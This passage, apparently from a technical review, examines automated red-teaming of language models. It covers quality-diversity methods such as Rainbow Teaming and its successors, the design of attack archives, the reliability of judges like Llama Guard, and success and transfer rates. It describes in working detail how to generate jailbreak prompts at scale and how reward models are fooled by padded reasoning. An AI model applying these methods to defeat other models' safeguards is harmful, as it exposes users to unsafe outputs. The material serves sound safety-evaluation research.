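They concluded that both models could stand in for people, because the models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, since most of the responses were unsafe. A referee that randomly labelled 77% of the responses unsafe would agree with a person about 61% of the time.

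The table also suggests that the two referees tend to make different kinds of error, although they agree with people at similar rates. The following rough estimates take the human labels as correct. Llama Guard disagreed with a person on about 22 responses in 100 and labelled 7 more unsafe than the person did, which implies 14 or 15 false alarms and 7 or 8 missed harms. GPT-4 disagreed on 19 and labelled 4 fewer unsafe, which implies 7 or 8 false alarms and 11 or 12 missed harms.

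With the same numbers, correcting by precision gives too low a success rate. About 81% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts match the human ones, and multiplying its 77% success rate by 81% gives about 62%, well below the human figure of 70%. The correction removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the harms that Llama Guard missed.

Experts found a larger gap when Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that make a model assist with cyberattacks or write insecure code. The automatic referee, two language models following a published test called CyberSecEval, rated every prompt in the final archives a success.

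| Target model | Automatic success rate | Expert success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.80 |

For the two larger targets, the experts rejected one success in five. The referee was made up of these same two models, so each helped to judge its own responses. This might have contributed to the gap, but the larger models' responses could also be harder to judge, and the experts assessed only one run per target. Because the referee also guided the search, its success rate of 1.00 mainly shows that the search found responses the referee counts as successes.

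### A checking procedure

The steps below can guard against most of these errors. The tester should set the definition of a flaw and the number of attempts before the search starts, because changing either one later changes what the final count means.

1. Confirm that the evaluator returns sensible scores on a few known examples. Shihab and Afrin's program could not read the scores of one PRM and recorded zero throughout. Those zeros would have looked like perfect resistance to attack, so they excluded the model.

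2. Score every elite again, with fresh responses if the target model's output varies. An archive that keeps the highest score it has seen will favour lucky measurements. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for reward functions in which every finalist from an evolutionary optimiser scored lower on re-evaluation. Every finalist from random search scored higher, so luck may not be the whole explanation, and the analysis was exploratory.

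3. Apply an evaluator that had no influence on the search. In Rainbow Teaming's standard version, Llama Guard did not decide which prompts survived, but its scores steered the search toward weak cells. GPT-4 was therefore the more independent of the two. The held-out evaluator should preferably come from a different family of models, and its verdicts should not affect later rounds of the search.

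4. Have people label a random sample spread over the cells, without showing them the evaluator's verdict. If 80 of 100 sampled entries prove genuine, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Edits to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so Shihab and Afrin calculate uncertainty by resampling whole problems. A sample of candidates that the evaluator rejected is also necessary if the tester wants to estimate missed harms.

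5. Set a minimum effect size, and report how the count changes as it rises. A tiny increase in score may be a rounding difference. In Shihab and Afrin's main test, 17% of problems had an edit that raised the score at all while making the answer wrong, but only 8% had one that raised it by more than 0.05 and 3% by more than 0.2.

6. Run a control with harmless edits, which lack the feature that supposedly fools the evaluator. Shihab and Afrin first thought that deceptive wording was necessary. They then spent the same budget on plain edits, all of which also changed the final number so that the answer was wrong. The search found 47 exploits, and all of them came from the two kinds of edit that added empty text. Dropping a step, swapping numbers or altering an intermediate result never raised the score. The padding was enough without any deception, and they withdrew the earlier explanation.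 For a safety classifier, a similar control would put harmless requests through the same rewording as the attacks. If the classifier also flags the harmless responses to those requests, it is probably reacting to the style.

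## Choosing the features that define the archive

In MAP-Elites, a candidate competes only with others in its own cell, so the descriptor determines which flaws count as different. The run worked by hand used length and tone, so two long answers in the same tone compete for the same cell even if they fool the reward model in unrelated ways.

### Categories and lengths

Fixed categories are the easiest features to interpret. Samvelyan and colleagues crossed ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings, for a total of 100 cells. A row of weak attacks shows which kind of harm the search has failed to elicit. But the categories don't change during the run, so they cover only what their designers thought of.

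Risk categories and attack styles can overlap. A request for help with an online scam could belong under fraud or cybercrime, and it can use both slang and role play. Prompts with different labels can therefore be similar. The labels can also affect whether an attack counts as successful. Llama Guard classified an attack as successful only if the response violated the risk category of its cell, while GPT-4 accepted any unsafe response.

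Measuring length needs no judgement, because a program can count characters. For trivia questions, Samvelyan and colleagues divided lengths from 24 to 96 characters into ten ranges of about seven characters each. The feature was useful there because it pushed the search towards short questions, where a language model left most of its gaps when it wrote every question from scratch. But making a question seven characters longer rarely exposes a different flaw. The same false belief about a ship can fill two cells, one with a short question and one with a long one.

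### Features scored by a language model

Some differences between prompts depend on meaning, which no simple program can measure. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had a language model score each prompt from 0 to 1 on two features. One was how indirectly the prompt makes its request, from a plain question to an elaborate metaphor. The other was how much authority its writer claims, from none to that of an administrator. They divided each scale into 25 ranges, which gave the archive 625 cells.

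Graded scores let a search move gradually from one cell to the next, but these ranges are only 0.04 wide, so a small inconsistency in the scoring model can put the same prompt in a different cell.

The scoring model may also tend to give round numbers. Four of the 25 ranges (those starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76) contain no multiple of 0.05. A scorer that used only such multiples could reach 441 of the 625 cells, or 71%, which is close to the highest coverage in the main experiments, 72%. On one target model, Munshi and colleagues found narrow bands of less harmful responses at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. They suggest that the target model recognises authority at discrete thresholds. But the bands lie close to three of the four ranges that a rounding scorer would skip, so the scoring may have produced them.

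### Edit type by edit size

Shihab and Afrin's archive has 25 cells, one for each combination of five types and five sizes of edit to a chain of reasoning. The five types add an unjustified confident conclusion, add empty checking steps, wrap the wrong result in formal mathematical language, replace the final number with a nearby wrong one, or repeat the wrong answer. A program makes each edit, so its type and size are known. A row full of exploits indicates which kind of text the PRM overrates.

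The sizes are not comparable between rows. For padding, size is the number of checking steps added, while for a replaced number it is the distance between the right and wrong values. One weakness can also fill a whole row. In one run, all 20 exploits that Shihab and Afrin found were padding edits, which could occupy at most five cells, a fifth of the grid. They acknowledge that edits in the same cell may differ greatly in meaning, and that a new type of edit would have no cell.

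### Assigning a cell or measuring it

A search can choose a cell first and then generate a candidate to fit it, or it can generate a candidate first and then classify it. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the cell first, then had a language model rewrite a stored prompt, once for that cell's risk category and once for its attack style. The result then competed for the cell.

They give three reasons for this order: it avoids relying on a classifier that might be wrong, it prevents the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories, and it lets the search concentrate on cells that don't yet hold a strong prompt. The weakness of this order is that the rewriting model may not follow its instructions. The second rewriting can undo the first, or the model can leave the style unchanged, and the prompt still enters the archive under the chosen label.

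Munshi and colleagues mutated each prompt first, then measured which cell it belonged in. This catches mutations that missed their target, but it makes every placement depend on the scorer, as in the puzzle archive that filled with mislabelled entries. Scoring errors affect rare cells most. Suppose 1% of all prompts belong in a certain cell, and the scorer recognises all of them but also places 2% of the other prompts there. About two-thirds of the prompts placed in that cell would then not belong there. If each prompt were instead assigned to the cell its mutation targeted, a rewriting model that failed one time in five would misplace about a fifth of the prompts in rare and common cells alike.

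A tester can combine the two methods by assigning each candidate a cell, measuring the result and discarding any candidate that doesn't match its cell. This takes an extra model call for each candidate. A prompt then ends up in the wrong cell only if the rewriting fails and the scorer wrongly marks the result as a match.

### Near-copies in many cells

A rewritten prompt can have an advantage in the competition for a cell when it fails to adopt the requested style. If the original prompt already works, a version that barely changes it will probably work too, and it can beat one that attempts the style. The archive then fills with near-copies of a few strong prompts under many labels.

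To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded any new prompt that was too similar to its parent. They measured similarity with BLEU, a score designed to evaluate machine translation. BLEU calculates the shares of a text's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference text, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference.

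For example, "tell me a story about a thief" and "tell me a story about a baker" have 6/7 of their single words, 5/6 of their two-word sequences, 4/5 of their three-word sequences and 3/4 of their four-word sequences in common. The geometric mean of these shares is about 0.81, which is above the filter's limit of 0.6, so the filter would have discarded the second sentence as a child of the first. In practice, it discarded about 24% of the new prompts.

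Self-BLEU applies the same score to a whole collection by comparing each text with all the others as references and averaging the results. A collection of identical texts scores 1, and one with no shared words scores 0. The compression ratio is how many times smaller a standard file-compression program makes the text, so it is higher for repetitive text. The next table compares archives with and without the filter, averaged over three runs.

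| | ASR according to GPT-4 | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0.92 | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without the filter | 0.99 | 0.79 | 6.35 |

The unfiltered archive has a higher success rate. But the rate counts cells, so a prompt that works under any label adds a success for every cell it occupies, even though a tester needs to find it only once. Samvelyan and colleagues note that such a prompt is still worth finding, because it exposes a failure that doesn't depend on the category.

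The filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can be near-copies of each other. BLEU also measures only overlap in wording, so a thorough paraphrase passes the filter and lowers self-BLEU even if it uses the same trick. A self-BLEU of 0.42 therefore shows that the prompts are worded differently, but they may still exploit the same flaws.

### Grid size and budget

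A finer grid separates more candidates but leaves fewer evaluations for each cell. The table gives the average number of evaluations per cell and, in brackets, the share of cells that would receive at least one if every evaluation landed in a random cell. For N evaluations and M cells, this share is 1 − (1 − 1/M)^N.

| Evaluations | 25 cells | 100 cells | 625 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.8 (84%) | 0.45 (36%) | 0.07 (7%) |
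| 2,000 | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 3.2 (96%) |
| 15,000 | 600 (100%) | 150 (100%) | 24 (100%) |

The first run by Shihab and Afrin used 45 evaluations per chain of reasoning and filled 1,213 cells across 67 chains, or about 18 of 25 cells (72%) per chain. This is less than random placement would give, because the search kept returning to cells it had already filled. Each cell received fewer than two evaluations on average, so many elites had little or no competition. Such an elite is an example of what its cell can hold, but a poor estimate of the worst flaw in it.

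More queries don't guarantee a full grid either. Munshi and colleagues used 15,000 queries on a grid of 625 cells. That many prompts placed at random would fill practically every cell, but the search filled between 36% and 72%, depending on the target model. With 3,000 queries on each of five other models, average coverage was between 19% and 28%. A prompt also had to reach a harm score of 0.05 to enter an empty cell, so a cell could stay empty because no prompt landed there or because every prompt that did drew a harmless response.

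Budgets can also be larger than the iteration count suggests. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations on 100 cells, and each iteration handled a batch of prompts. Their paper gives the batch size as 16 in one place and 32 in another, so the search made an average of 320 or 640 attempts per cell before the similarity filter, rather than 20.

A sparse grid can still help. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) used a MAP-Elites grid to design the observations and rewards for a learning agent. Each run evaluated only 30 candidates and typically filled 15 to 20 cells. According to the paper, this was enough to keep the search from repeatedly refining a single design. But in such a run, at most 15 candidates can have landed in a cell that was already filled, so the search did little to improve designs within a cell.

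It makes sense to decide the evaluation budget before choosing the grid size. A tester with 2,000 evaluations who wants about 20 attempts per cell can use 100 cells. Adding a third feature with ten levels would create 1,000 cells and leave two attempts for each.

### Two blind spots

When answers that exploit two different flaws fall in one cell, the archive keeps only the stronger answer. In the run worked by hand, answer F lost its cell to B, although both scored above the tester's threshold. If B fooled the reward model by restating the question and F by citing an invented source, the tester would never learn that citing an invented source works.

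The grid that Munshi and colleagues used can discard a prompt that elicits one kind of harm in favor of a prompt that elicits another. They scored each response for ten kinds of harm, from malware to privacy violations, and used the highest of the ten as the prompt's score. If two prompts are equally indirect and claim equal authority, one that elicits malware with a score of 0.9 therefore replaces one that exposes private data with a score of 0.8.

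The remedy is to store several candidates per cell, an extension that Samvelyan and colleagues suggest. This takes no extra evaluations, since the search has already scored the candidates it would otherwise discard, but it leaves more entries to check. It also needs a rule against near-copies, or variants of the highest-scoring candidate will fill the extra places.

The second blind spot is a flaw that depends on something no feature measures. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that thank the user at both the beginning and the end, but gives no extra reward for thanks in only one place. On a grid of length and tone, the search discards an answer with thanks only at the beginning unless it scores highest for its length and tone. The search can therefore easily lose an answer that would reveal the flaw if thanks were added at the end. A feature that counted expressions of thanks would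 help preserve such answers by giving them a separate cell for each length and tone.

Storing more candidates per cell helps less here, because nothing pushes the search to produce the missing variation. The finished archive's coverage doesn't show the gap either, since it counts only the cells that the tester defined. The tester can look for missed flaws by running a second search with different features and comparing the results.

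### Features learned during the search

Some researchers learn the features instead of choosing them by hand. In robotics, *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) describes a search algorithm that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Those numbers serve as the descriptor. As the search produces new behaviours, the algorithm retrains the network and recalculates the descriptors. It performed about as well as existing methods while needing much less prior knowledge of the task.

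*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives descriptors for simulated control tasks from how often a controller visits each situation and takes each action. It keeps the few dimensions that capture the most variation in behaviour.

Learned features can pick up differences that nobody anticipated, but they have no names, so a tester has to read the entries to find out what a region contains. If the features change during the search, two elites from separate cells may end up in the same cell, and the archive then has to drop one. The features that vary most may also be irrelevant to the evaluator. Texts often differ most in topic, for example, while a flaw may depend on a single closing phrase.

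A language model can propose features that have names. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) does this for robot arms and tries the proposals one after another. According to the paper, it is easy to get a descriptor that seems relevant, but hard to find one that both drives exploration and yields useful variety.

Clustering does without a grid altogether. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), the search groups adversarial prompts into niches as it runs. Each niche holds up to 25 prompts, and prompts that fit nowhere wait in a reserve from which new niches can form. The distance between two prompts is

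0.7 · (1 − c)/2 + 0.3 · m,

where c is the cosine similarity of their embeddings and m, between 0 and 1, is the difference between the moderation scores of the responses. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

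Setting these weights is also a way of choosing features. The search merges two niches if their leading prompts are less than 0.25 apart. Leading prompts with identical moderation scores stay separate only if c is below about 0.29, so their meanings must be quite different. Those with identical embeddings stay separate only if m exceeds 0.83. The niches therefore depend mainly on what the prompts are about, and two ways of exploiting the same topic will often share a niche.

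Over five runs, the version with niches reached a peak toxicity of about 0.73, compared with 0.47 without them. However, Shelar and Desell used the same toxicity scorer to guide the search and to measure the result, and they did not compare their method with a MAP-Elites archive.

Without a fixed grid, an archive's size is also a poor measure of its breadth. *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, lets a language model decide whether each new entry differs enough from its nearest neighbours. The archive kept growing throughout the run, but the average distance between its entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that later entries were distinct but fell within the region the archive already spanned.

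## Building an archive of adversarial prompts

Samvelyan and colleagues present Rainbow Teaming as the first use of quality-diversity search to attack language models, and most later work on archives of adversarial prompts builds on it.

### One pass through the loop

For safety tests, the archive is the grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles described earlier. A language model writes the first prompts for the risk categories, then rewrites them in the different attack styles, so the search can start without example prompts. Each later pass has seven steps.

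1. Pick a stored prompt as the parent, with the same chance for every prompt.
2. Pick a different cell as the destination, with a preference for cells whose current prompts are weak.
3. Have a language model rewrite the parent for the destination's risk category, then rewrite the result for its attack style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the target model and record the response.
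6. If the destination is empty, store the prompt there. Otherwise, have a judge model decide whether the new response or the elite's response is more unsafe.
7. Replace the elite if the new response wins, and keep it otherwise.

Suppose the parent is a role-play prompt about planning a crime, and the destination cell holds fraud prompts with misspellings. The rewriting model changes the subject to fraud and then adds misspellings. The new prompt competes only with the current elite in that cell, and the parent stays in its own cell.

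Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the judge compares the two responses twice in each order. It ignores the prompts, so an alarming prompt gains no advantage if the target model refuses to answer it.

Each pass takes two calls to the rewriting model, one to the target model and four to the judge. A run of 2,000 passes therefore takes 14,000 batched calls, or up to 224,000 individual calls with batches of 16. More than half go to the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for both rewriting and judging, and a run typically took about two days.

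### The preference for weak cells

To decide which cells are weak, the search gives each one a fitness, F. This is the probability of "unsafe" that Llama Guard assigns to the response stored there. According to the text of the paper, the search favours cells with low fitness. But the pseudocode makes the chance of choosing a cell z proportional to

exp(F(z) / t),

where t is a temperature that sets the strength of the preference. Samvelyan and colleagues used t = 0.1. With that value, the printed formula chooses a cell with a fitness of 0.9 about 1,100 times as often as one with a fitness of 0.2, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

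The sign is almost certainly a misprint. A comment beside the formula describes a preference for low fitness, and two later methods that build on Rainbow Teaming, *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) and *FERRET* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025), use the expected sign, exp((1 − F(z)) / t). Copying the original pseudocode as printed produces a search that keeps returning to the cells it has already solved.

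Even with the right sign, a temperature of 0.1 biases sampling very strongly toward low-fitness cells. If 99 cells have a fitness of 0.9 and one has a fitness of 0.2, the weak cell receives about 92% of the attempts. This is useful if more attempts can improve that cell, but wasteful if no prompt there can succeed against the target model. When Toh and colleagues re-ran Rainbow Teaming, two of the eleven risk categories still had no successful prompt at the end.

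### Success rates and transfer

The attack success rate (ASR) in these experiments is measured only on the prompts in the finished archive. Each of those prompts was selected from an average of several hundred attempts, so the ASR is much higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

After 2,000 iterations, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three runs, was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The larger 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat were no safer, with rates of 90% or more.

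Placing instructions that stress safety before each prompt helped more. When Samvelyan and colleagues did this with Llama 2-chat 7B, the ASR fell from 92% to 51% according to GPT-4, and from 95% to 74% according to Llama Guard. The model also began to refuse some harmless questions. The gap between the two ASR estimates widened, which fits the earlier estimate that Llama Guard raises more false alarms, since it can raise more of them when more responses are harmless.

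Samvelyan and colleagues then tested each archive on models it had not been built for. The table gives the ASR according to Llama Guard, and a prompt counts as successful if any of four responses is unsafe.

| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
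| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the prompts worked about half as often on another model as on the original target. Archives built against the two Llama models succeeded on other models 62% of the time, compared with 30% for archives built against Mistral and Vicuna. This is probably because simple prompts already work on the less guarded models. The judge favours whichever response is more harmful, so nothing pushes the search toward prompts that would also overcome a stronger refusal.

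A tester who wants to reuse an archive should therefore build it against the most resistant model available. A shared origin doesn't reliably predict whether prompts will transfer between models. Vicuna is a further-trained version of Llama 2, yet the prompts in its archive worked on Mistral 93% of the time and on Llama 2-chat only 3%.

### Whether stored prompts serve as stepping stones

Samvelyan and colleagues expected stored prompts to work as stepping stones between categories. For example, a prompt that gets a model to help plan a crime may need only small changes to get it to help with hacking. They compared the full method with two reduced versions, using Llama 2-chat 7B as the target.

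To test whether building on stored prompts helps, one version wrote every candidate from scratch, starting from the risk category and then applying the attack style. The other version rewrote stored prompts but kept each new prompt in its parent's cell, which amounts to 100 separate searches. This tested whether moving prompts between cells helps. The full method outperformed both.

The comparison with the same-cell version may not isolate the effect of moving prompts between cells. The full method prefers weak cells when choosing a destination. If the same-cell version picks its parent uniformly and stays in the parent's cell, it also loses that preference, and may do worse partly because it spends attempts on cells it had already solved. The similarity filter may also discard more of its candidates, because the rewriting model has little to change in a prompt that already fits its category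 and style. A version that chose a weak cell and rewrote that cell's own prompt would remove the first problem.

Neither comparison shows that the grid itself is necessary. A search that kept its best prompts in a single pool could also reuse them as parents.

The trivia experiment measured the value of stored parents. Its archive sorted questions by ten topics, four question words and ten lengths, which makes 400 cells, although the paper's list of settings gives the archive size as 100. A question that passed the judge's check described earlier had a fitness of 1. A question that failed had a fitness of 0.1 and could enter only an empty cell, where it could still serve as a parent for later questions.

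| | Mean fitness | Coverage | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| With stored parents | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Every question written from scratch | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Coverage here is visitation coverage, which includes cells with failed questions. If the mean fitness is an average over filled cells, about 90% of the stored questions were successful with stored parents and 77% without. Multiplying by coverage then gives the share of all cells that held a successful question, which is about 87% compared with 69%. This gap is larger than the gap in either fitness or coverage alone. Still, writing every question from scratch filled more than two-thirds of the grid with successes, so most cells did not need stepping stones. The judge that guided the search also decided which questions succeeded, with no outside check.

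Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely than a directed attack to produce a prompt for one specific behaviour. A prompt about any kind of fraud can fill the fraud cell, and the search does not target a particular kind.

### Adding a memory to each cell

When a new prompt beats the one in a cell, Rainbow Teaming discards the old one. Ruby Teaming keeps the last three winning prompts for each cell. A language model adds a short critique of how well each prompt drew harmful responses, and the rewriting model receives these critiques when it applies the attack style.

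Toh and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 74% for their method, compared with 54% for their own re-run of Rainbow Teaming, on a grid of eleven risk categories and ten attack styles. The target was Llama 2-chat 7B, and Llama Guard 2 judged the results. Their method produced 22 more successful prompts out of 110, with 13 of the 22 coming from the specialised advice and privacy categories.

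Toh and colleagues also report greater diversity, with Simpson's index rising from 0.87 to 0.90. If nᵢ is the number of successful prompts in risk category i and N is the total, the index is

1 − Σ (nᵢ / N)².

The index measures only how evenly the successes are spread over the categories, so ten copies of the same trick in ten categories would count as diverse. With eleven categories, its maximum is about 0.91, so both archives were already close to it. The index also tends to rise with the ASR, because each category has only ten cells and new successes can only fill cells where earlier attempts had failed.

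The effect of memory may not be stable. After 1,000 iterations, the ASR was 62% with two stored prompts per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four. There is no obvious reason why a fourth prompt would lower the ASR so much, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

A further test suggests that each elite represents a wider group of working prompts. Toh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write variations on their 81 successful prompts. It produced 271, and 61% of them also worked.

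### Filtering and ranking the candidates

Ferret changes the loop by writing several candidates per pass instead of one and discarding any that Llama Guard 2 does not assign to the intended risk category. A scoring function then picks the best of the rest and compares it with the current elite. Pala and colleagues tried four scoring functions, including Llama Guard 2's probability and a reward model trained to rank adversarial prompts. These are some of their results on Llama 2-chat 7B.

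| | ASR according to Llama Guard 2 | ASR according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run of Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% |
| Re-run with the category filter added | 89% | 81% |
| Ferret, ranked by Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% |
| Ferret, ranked by the trained reward model | 95% | 95% |

Pala and colleagues describe the last row as an improvement of 46 percentage points over Rainbow Teaming. That figure comes from Llama Guard 2, which, like Llama Guard in the original experiments, counts only violations of the cell's own risk category. With GPT-4 as the judge and no such restriction, the gain was three points. On Llama 3-Instruct 8B, Ferret scored 89% and the re-run scored 90%.

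Ferret's main achievement is therefore that its prompts match their labels, and the filter alone accounts for 40 of the 46 points. Correct labels help someone who wants to know which categories need repair. However, Llama Guard 2 both runs the filter and measures the result, which favours the filtered versions. The problem is clearest in the version that uses Llama Guard 2 for ranking, which gets a perfect score from that classifier but 78% from GPT-4. Samvelyan and colleagues found a similar result when they let Llama Guard choose the elites.

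Ranking several candidates also saved time, mostly early in the run. Ferret with the reward model reached a 75% attack success rate, as measured with Llama Guard 2, in 112 minutes, while Rainbow Teaming with the category filter took 202 minutes. Ferret reached 90% in 299 minutes and Rainbow Teaming in 352. The reward model required 24,000 ranked pairs of prompts, which Pala and colleagues produced by running a version of the search beforehand.

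### Storing many prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes the limit of one prompt per cell. It stores every prompt whose response has at least a 60% probability of being unsafe according to a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B. The classifier scores each response separately, so the search does not have to compare each new prompt with every prompt already in the cell. But this also gives up the pairwise comparisons that Samvelyan and colleagues had adopted to make the search less prone to exploiting the judge.

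Dang and colleagues ran RainbowPlus and their own version of Rainbow Teaming for 1,000 iterations each, starting from six sets of harmful questions. They measured the ASR with the larger Llama Guard 3 8B. The table gives the range over the six sets, and the last column uses only the highest-scoring RainbowPlus prompt in each cell.

| Target model | Rainbow Teaming, re-run | RainbowPlus, all prompts | RainbowPlus, best per cell |
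|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36–47% | 70–76% | 82–90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3–14% | 40–87% | 66–91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29–32% | 79–87% | 90–94% |
| Ministral 8B | 54–64% | 87–89% | 96–97% |

The last column shows that RainbowPlus did better even with one prompt per cell, but the experiment does not separate several possible causes. RainbowPlus generated 20 candidates per pass and had more parents to choose from in its archive. The classifier that guided the search also belongs to the same family as the one that measured the results, so the two may share mistakes.

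RainbowPlus also produced about 100 times as many prompts (10,418 for Ministral, compared with 100), largely because the Rainbow Teaming archive had only 100 places. As described, RainbowPlus does not compare a new prompt with those already in its cell, so near-copies can accumulate. Dang and colleagues found similar diversity of wording in the two archives, but for RainbowPlus they measured only the best prompt in each cell, so the diversity of the other 10,000 or so is unknown.

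In another test, Dang and colleagues gave RainbowPlus 400 fixed harmful requests and counted how many it could get each of twelve models to fulfil. Its average success rate was 81.1%, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest of the nine other attacks. Almost all of this lead comes from Llama 2 7B Chat, where RainbowPlus succeeded on 79.0% of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 36.3%. Over the other eleven models, their averages were 81.3% and 80.9%. On GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two closed models, RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6% of requests, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo. RainbowPlus took about 1.5 hours per experiment, compared with 13.5 for AutoDAN-Turbo.

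### Evolving something other than a single prompt

Other successors change what the search rewrites or stores. *RedTWIZ* (2025) fills a 10 × 10 grid with multi-turn conversations and scores them mainly on whether the target model writes malicious code. These conversations can expose failures that depend on earlier turns. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the rewriting model adopt personas of expert attackers and ordinary users to widen the range of strategies.

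*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve attack strategies that a person can interpret, instead of token sequences. Its grid sorts attacks by strategy type and by how they encode the request, so the filled grid shows where each target model is weak. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was vulnerable to hypothetical framing and to requests spread over several turns, with a fitness of 0.8. This fitness is a score from the search, not the share of attacks that a person confirmed.

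*AgenticRed* (2026) evolves whole attack programs. A language model writes new programs based on an archive of earlier ones and their results. Each generation produces several programs, but the archive keeps only the best performers. This is closer to objective-driven search than to MAP-Elites, because the archive has no separate cells where a program that scores poorly but works in an unusual way could survive.

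### Which results other groups have repeated

The follow-up papers re-ran Rainbow Teaming as a baseline, which gives some evidence on whether its results replicate elsewhere. The table leaves out targets with no close match.

| Experiment | Rewriting model | Target model | ASR for any unsafe response | ASR for the cell's own category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2-chat 7B | 92% | 95% |
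| Toh and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | not reported | 54% |
| Pala and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | 92% | 49% |
| Pala and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 90% | 60% |
| Dang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 36–47% | not reported |

Pala and colleagues thus came close to the original result for unsafe responses of any kind, on the same two Llama models and with a much smaller rewriting model, but they did not reproduce the high success rate within each category. Toh and colleagues found a similarly low rate, but the two papers share several authors, so they are hardly independent confirmations. Both groups suggest the smaller rewriting model as a likely cause, which is plausible because a weaker model would more often write a prompt that works but belongs in another cell. The re-runs also used different risk categories and a newer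 version of Llama Guard, so the rewriting model's size may not explain the whole difference.

The low rates that Dang and colleagues measured are harder to interpret because their rewriting model was smaller still, their target was a newer Llama model, and their search ran for half as many iterations. All the re-runs also come from papers that propose a replacement for Rainbow Teaming, so the researchers who ran them had less reason to tune it carefully.

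Other researchers would find it difficult to repeat the experiments exactly because Samvelyan and colleagues withheld the instructions they gave to the rewriting model, to prevent misuse. Those instructions determine what each mutation does. The stepping-stone experiments rest on three runs against one target model, and the follow-up papers offer no comparable check of them or of the trivia results. Pala and colleagues report that Ferret's prompts also work on larger models, which supports the general finding that prompts transfer but not the figure of about half.

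## Training attackers that are rewarded for variety

An archive search stores the prompts it finds and leaves the model that writes them unchanged. The alternative is to train that model, called the attacker. It writes a prompt, the target model responds, a judge scores the response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring prompts more likely. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

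r(x, y) − λ · KL(π, π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the judge's "unsafe" score for response y to prompt x. As in RLHF, the KL term penalises the attacker π for departing from its starting model π_ref, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective does not reward the attacker for finding a second kind of attack once one kind works.

### Why attackers collapse

A common training method compares attack prompts within a group. Each prompt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely. A prompt that succeeds with a familiar template gets the same reward as one that exposes something new, so small differences in success rate grow as training continues.

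Suppose two attack templates start out equally common and succeed 40% and 25% of the time. If each round of training makes a template's share proportional to its number of successes in the previous round, the ratio of the better template to the other grows by a factor of 1.6 per round. The better template makes up 91% of attacks after five rounds and 99% after ten, so the other almost disappears even though it still works 25% of the time.

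In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that, over 24 rounds, attacks most similar to earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those most similar to earlier failures. Tava attributes the attacker's loss of diversity to rewarding only success, and found that the size of the training updates had little effect. Retraining the target model along with the attacker only delayed the loss. After 12 rounds, Tava's measure of retained diversity was 0.891 with a target that kept learning and 0.496 with a fixed one. An evaluator under audit is normally fixed, so the lower figure is more relevant.

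A larger λ would keep the attacker closer to its more varied starting model. But *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this makes the attacker less effective if the starting model is bad at attacking.

### Paying for novelty

That paper proposed one of the early remedies, which was to add a payment for novelty. Its attacker maximises the average of

R(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x) + Σ λᵢ · Bᵢ(x),

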